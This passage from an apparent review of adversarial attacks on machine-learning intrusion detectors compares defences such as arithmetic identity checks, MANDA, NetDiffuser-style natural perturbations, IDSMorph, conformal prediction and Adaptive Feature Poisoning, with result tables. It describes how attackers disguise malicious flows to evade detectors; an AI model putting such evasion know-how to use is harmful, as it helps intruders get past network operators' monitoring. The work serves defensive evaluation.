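The test should also use real traffic, because edited records can make either the checks or the attack look stronger than it is. Espindola and colleagues built checks that looked strong against edited volume features but caught nothing in altered packets. The disguise that Bunzel and Siwakoti studied lost most of its effect when applied to actual packets.

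Finally, the test should report detection at a fixed false-positive rate. Many papers instead use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen benign record. A perfect check scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. AUROC covers every possible threshold, including many that would raise too many false alarms for any operator to use. Zaro's *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* reports that XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.949 on port scans that were missing from its training data, yet caught only 10% of them at a 1% false-positive rate. Most of the scans scored higher than most benign flows but lower than the most suspicious 1%.

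The fixed false-alarm rate has to cover the detector and the check together, since their false alarms add up. It also has to hold on later traffic. When Zaro set thresholds for a 1% rate on earlier benign flows, the rate on later flows was 1.4% to 1.6%. On a network with a million benign flows a day, that increase would add 4,000 to 6,000 false alarms daily.

### Altered records that obey the arithmetic

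Derived-feature identities are the easiest check to test against an informed attacker, who knows which equations the check will apply. Zaro's eight identities held for every unaltered test flow, while an average of 74% to 93% of altered flows broke at least one.

Once Zaro enforced the identities, this check would catch nothing, so it could help only if obeying them made the attacks worse at fooling the detectors. The table gives detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate. The first two columns of figures show the worst result from several attacks at budgets up to 0.2, and the last two show results from an attack that queries the detector's score, at a budget of 0.5.

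| Detector | Up to 0.2, as edited | Up to 0.2, identities enforced | 0.5, as edited | 0.5, identities enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| XGBoost | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| 1D-CNN | 90.9% | 94.3% | 18.7% | 20.7% |
| FT-Transformer | 94.6% | 93.2% | 66.7% | 65.6% |

The differences at a budget of 0.5 were not statistically significant, but a test with only five runs could easily have missed a moderate effect. This is especially true for the 1D-CNN, whose detection rate on the unrepaired records ranged from 7.1% to 31.5% between runs. At smaller budgets, enforcing the identities seemed to slightly help the 1D-CNN and hurt the FT-Transformer. If enforcing the identities does hinder attackers, the effect is small and inconsistent.

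An operator should therefore not rely on an identity check to stop an attacker who expects it. The check is still a low-effort way to expose software faults or careless tampering.

The result does not extend to checks built on looser relations learned from data. It also does not show that the repaired records could exist as traffic, because Zaro generated no packets. An attacker who sends real packets may be unable to produce the values that fooled the detector.

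### Records that stay close to real data

MANDA and similar checks look for records that seem out of place among genuine ones, so they should catch fewer altered records if an attack makes them look more natural. *NetDiffuser* (Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a diffusion model, a type of generative model best known for producing images. The model produced altered flow records that stayed statistically close to real data. The attacker had full access to the neural network used as the intrusion detector.

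They compared their records with those from ordinary attacks, using MANDA and Artifact as the checks. The table shows each check's AUROC for their simplest network, with FGSM as the ordinary attack.

| Dataset | Artifact, ordinary attack | Artifact, NetDiffuser | MANDA, ordinary attack | MANDA, NetDiffuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.999 | 0.502 | 0.918 | 0.758 |
| CICIDS2017 | 0.990 | 0.525 | 0.890 | 0.858 |
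| CICDDoS2019 | 0.941 | 0.632 | 0.993 | 0.922 |

On the first two datasets, Artifact was nearly perfect against the ordinary attack but close to chance against the more natural attack. An operator who chose a check by its score on the ordinary attack would have picked the wrong check.

The paper's abstract gives the reduction in AUROC as "at least 0.267", but in the detailed results 0.267 is the largest reduction for MANDA. Several of MANDA's reductions were below 0.05, and in one test its score did not fall. Kumar and colleagues give Artifact's largest reduction as 0.534. NetDiffuser therefore seriously weakened Artifact, while its effect on MANDA varied widely with the dataset and the network.

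Staying close to real data also weakened the attack. On UNSW-NB15, FGSM reduced the network's accuracy from 89% to 16%, while the NetDiffuser version reduced it only to 66%. Defenders hope for this, because an attacker who has to avoid a check has less freedom to fool the detector. But filtering the traffic with MANDA raised accuracy from 16% to 62% under ordinary FGSM and lowered it from 66% to 47% under the NetDiffuser version.

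Kumar and colleagues worked only with edited feature values and inspected some of the results by hand for implausible patterns, which is a much weaker test than sending traffic. They also report AUROC but not the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate, so an operator cannot tell how many altered records either check would catch at a manageable number of alerts. They leave attackers who know less about the network to future work.

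### Checking how clients use services

Even if a single flow looks natural, a defender can examine the pattern of flows around it. *IDSMorph* compares a flow with other visits to the same service and with visits to similar services on other servers. It also compares the client's sequence of visits to that service with other clients' sequences, and the client's behaviour across all services with everyone else's. It raises an alert if any of these four comparisons looks abnormal, so an impostor has to pass them all. This also gives each benign flow four chances to cause a false alarm.

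IDSMorph's designers ran two imitation tests. In the packet-level test, the attackers had full knowledge of benign traffic patterns and made malicious flows resemble them. Detection performance fell by less than 2 points on a 100-point scale. In the interaction-level test, the attackers also copied how they had seen legitimate users interact with services, and performance fell by less than 3 points.

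A related experiment tested three disguises: hiding traffic inside encrypted proxies, making it resemble background noise, and matching the packet lengths and byte patterns of normal traffic. Competing detectors' F1 scores dropped by more than 66 points, while IDSMorph's dropped by less than 2.

The designers attribute this partly to the information about interactions, and their other experiments support that explanation. Removing the component that models how clients use services lowered F1 by 13 points in ordinary detection, and replacing the separate references for each service with a single shared one lowered it by about 30 points.

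These are the most encouraging results for defenders among the recent tests of imitation, but the imitators were not fully adaptive. IDSMorph describes them as knowing normal traffic and does not mention them knowing the detector. It also states that the interaction-level result does not establish robustness against all such attacks. The imitated sessions still differed from real ones, and IDSMorph acknowledges that coordinated imitation of a client's behaviour across several services might remove the remaining evidence.

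The false-alarm figures need independent confirmation. The month-long trial covered 2.268 billion traffic records, of which less than 0.0005% (at most about 11,300) were malicious or anomalous. A precision of 0.9999 would mean roughly one false alarm in the month. The designers acknowledge that their attack records do not prove all other traffic was benign, so the perfect recall they report covers only the attacks they knew about.

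IDSMorph also seems sensitive to the similarity threshold it uses to group flows into services before judging them. Its F1 score was 0.9994 at the best threshold, 0.9601 at a slightly stricter one and 0.9102 at a slightly looser one. An operator without labelled attacks might struggle to find the best value. The IDSMorph paper reports the imitation results as losses in overall performance, without a separate false-positive rate, so readers can't easily tell how many false alerts an adjustment would add.

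### Calibrated thresholds

Some defences do not depend on finding inconsistencies in a record. Conformal prediction, which Li applied to intrusion detection in September 2026, aims to control how often a detector is wrong. It gives a set of labels instead of a single label, and the set should contain the right one with a chosen probability.

The operator starts with labelled flows that the model has not been trained on. Each flow's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct label. With 300 flows and a target of 95%, the threshold is the 286th-smallest score, because 301 × 0.95 rounds up to 286. For a new flow, the prediction set contains every label whose score is no higher than the threshold. If the new flows come from the same source as the calibration flows, the set will contain the right label at least 95% of the time, regardless of how good the model is. An analyst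 examines any flow whose set is empty or contains more than one label.

This does not set the false-positive rate, which the operator still has to measure. The guarantee also fails once an attacker changes the traffic, because the new flows no longer match the calibration flows. Li randomly changed the features an attacker can directly control, then tried calibrating on flows with the same kind of change. The table gives coverage, the share of flows whose prediction set contained the right label, for a language model based on LLaMA3-8B.

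| Dataset | Calibrated on unaltered flows | Calibrated on altered flows | Labels per set after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIKARI-2021 | 84.9% | 94.6% | Close to 1 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 39.0% | 95.0% | 4.2 |
| RT-IoT2022 | 9.0% | 96.7% | Several |

Recalibration restored coverage on all three datasets, but on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 the average set contained 4.2 of the five possible labels. A set that large almost always includes the correct label, but it rules out too few others to be useful, so most flows go to an analyst. XGBoost showed the same pattern, so language models were not the cause.

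Coverage can also be high overall but poor for a rare attack. In HIKARI-2021, coverage was near the target for the whole dataset but only 48% for one class. Setting a separate threshold for each class raised the lowest class coverage to 98% but made the prediction sets larger.

Li then tested attackers who chose which changes to make. One used XGBoost as a substitute for the real model. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, this attacker made 66% to 72% of the previously correct verdicts wrong, yet coverage stayed close to 95%. A stronger attacker could query the real model's score for the correct label, which few real attackers could do. Coverage then fell to about 87% for LLaMA3-8B and to between 76% and 79% for Qwen3-8B.

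Li also proved a limit on the damage. Let α be the error rate the operator accepts, and let δ be the largest change the attack makes to the probability that a score falls in any given set of values. Coverage is then at least

1 − α − δ.

With α = 0.05 and observed coverage of 76%, δ must have been at least 0.19. The operator cannot know δ before the attack, and a test can only give a lower bound on it. Li did not test an attacker who knew the threshold and aimed for it, but suggests that such an attacker could cause a larger δ.

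A stricter version excludes every feature the attacker can change and every feature calculated from those. Li tested it on RT-IoT2022 against the attacker who queries the model's score.

| Features the model uses | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.4–99.6% | 5–12% |
| All except directly controllable ones | 94.2% | 93.2% |
| As above, also without features calculated from them | 85.7–92.2% | Unchanged |

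In 180 attempts, the attack never altered anything the strictest version could read. That version's design guarantees this, provided that attackers cannot change any of the features listed as unreachable. But the list includes the flow's duration, which Zaro counts among the features an attacker can change, and the guarantee would not cover an attacker who could change it.

The strictest version lowered accuracy on ordinary traffic by 7 to 14 points. The middle version may be a better compromise. Li tried it only with LLaMA3-8B, where its accuracy under attack was 93.2%, compared with 85.7% for the strictest version of the same model. It has no guarantee, and a better attack might increase its small loss of accuracy. None of these experiments used real packets.

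### Disturbing the attacker's feedback

Another approach is to make the detector harder to study. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS*, propose Adaptive Feature Poisoning (AFP) to counter attackers who probe a detector and watch for signs of its reaction, such as slower responses. AFP adds small random errors to the feature values the detector reads, such as changing a packet size of 600 bytes to 603, so that an attacker cannot draw reliable conclusions from the feedback. Despite its name, it does not poison training data.

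AFP monitors signals such as processor use and response time. When they shift suddenly, it looks for features that differ from their usual values and adds more noise to those. For feature i, the largest possible error is

εᵢ = ε₀ + αδᵢ,

where ε₀ is a basic noise level, δᵢ is how far the feature has moved from normal, and α here controls the strength of the response.

Ennaji and colleagues tested a random forest on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 against three attackers, none of whom had access to the model's internals. One probed the model quietly, one used a substitute model to prepare attacks, and one searched for the model's decision boundary.

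| Attacker | Accuracy before AFP | Accuracy with AFP | Attacks caught before AFP | Attacks caught with AFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet probing | 85.2% | 89.1% | 18% | 3% |
| Substitute model | 25.5% | 61.5% | 95% | 42% |
| Boundary search | 17.0% | 90.0% | 10% | 1% |

Ennaji and colleagues present the higher accuracy as evidence that AFP works, but the detector caught fewer attacks in all three cases. In the quiet probing case, accuracy rose because the detector had almost stopped raising alerts. Of the 1,314,720 flows in that test data, 143,849 were attacks, so a detector that called every flow benign would score 89.1%, the same as the detector with AFP.

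Under the substitute-model attack, the published figures imply that the detector with AFP still wrongly flagged about 36% of benign flows. The boundary-search test had only 100 flows, and the results before AFP fit a mix of 90 benign flows and 10 attacks. If so, a detector that never raised an alert would again score 90% accuracy.

AFP caused no apparent harm in ordinary operation, where the detector caught 97% of attacks with an accuracy of 99.25%, but it was triggered for only 100 of more than 1.3 million flows and so had little chance to do harm. Ennaji and colleagues argue that misleading feedback will push attackers into riskier behaviour that defenders can spot, but they report no measurements of how attackers respond.

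They also do not describe any of the three attackers as knowing about AFP, so the results don't show what happens when an attacker expects unreliable feedback and allows for it. An impersonator who just copies ordinary traffic would not need the feedback.
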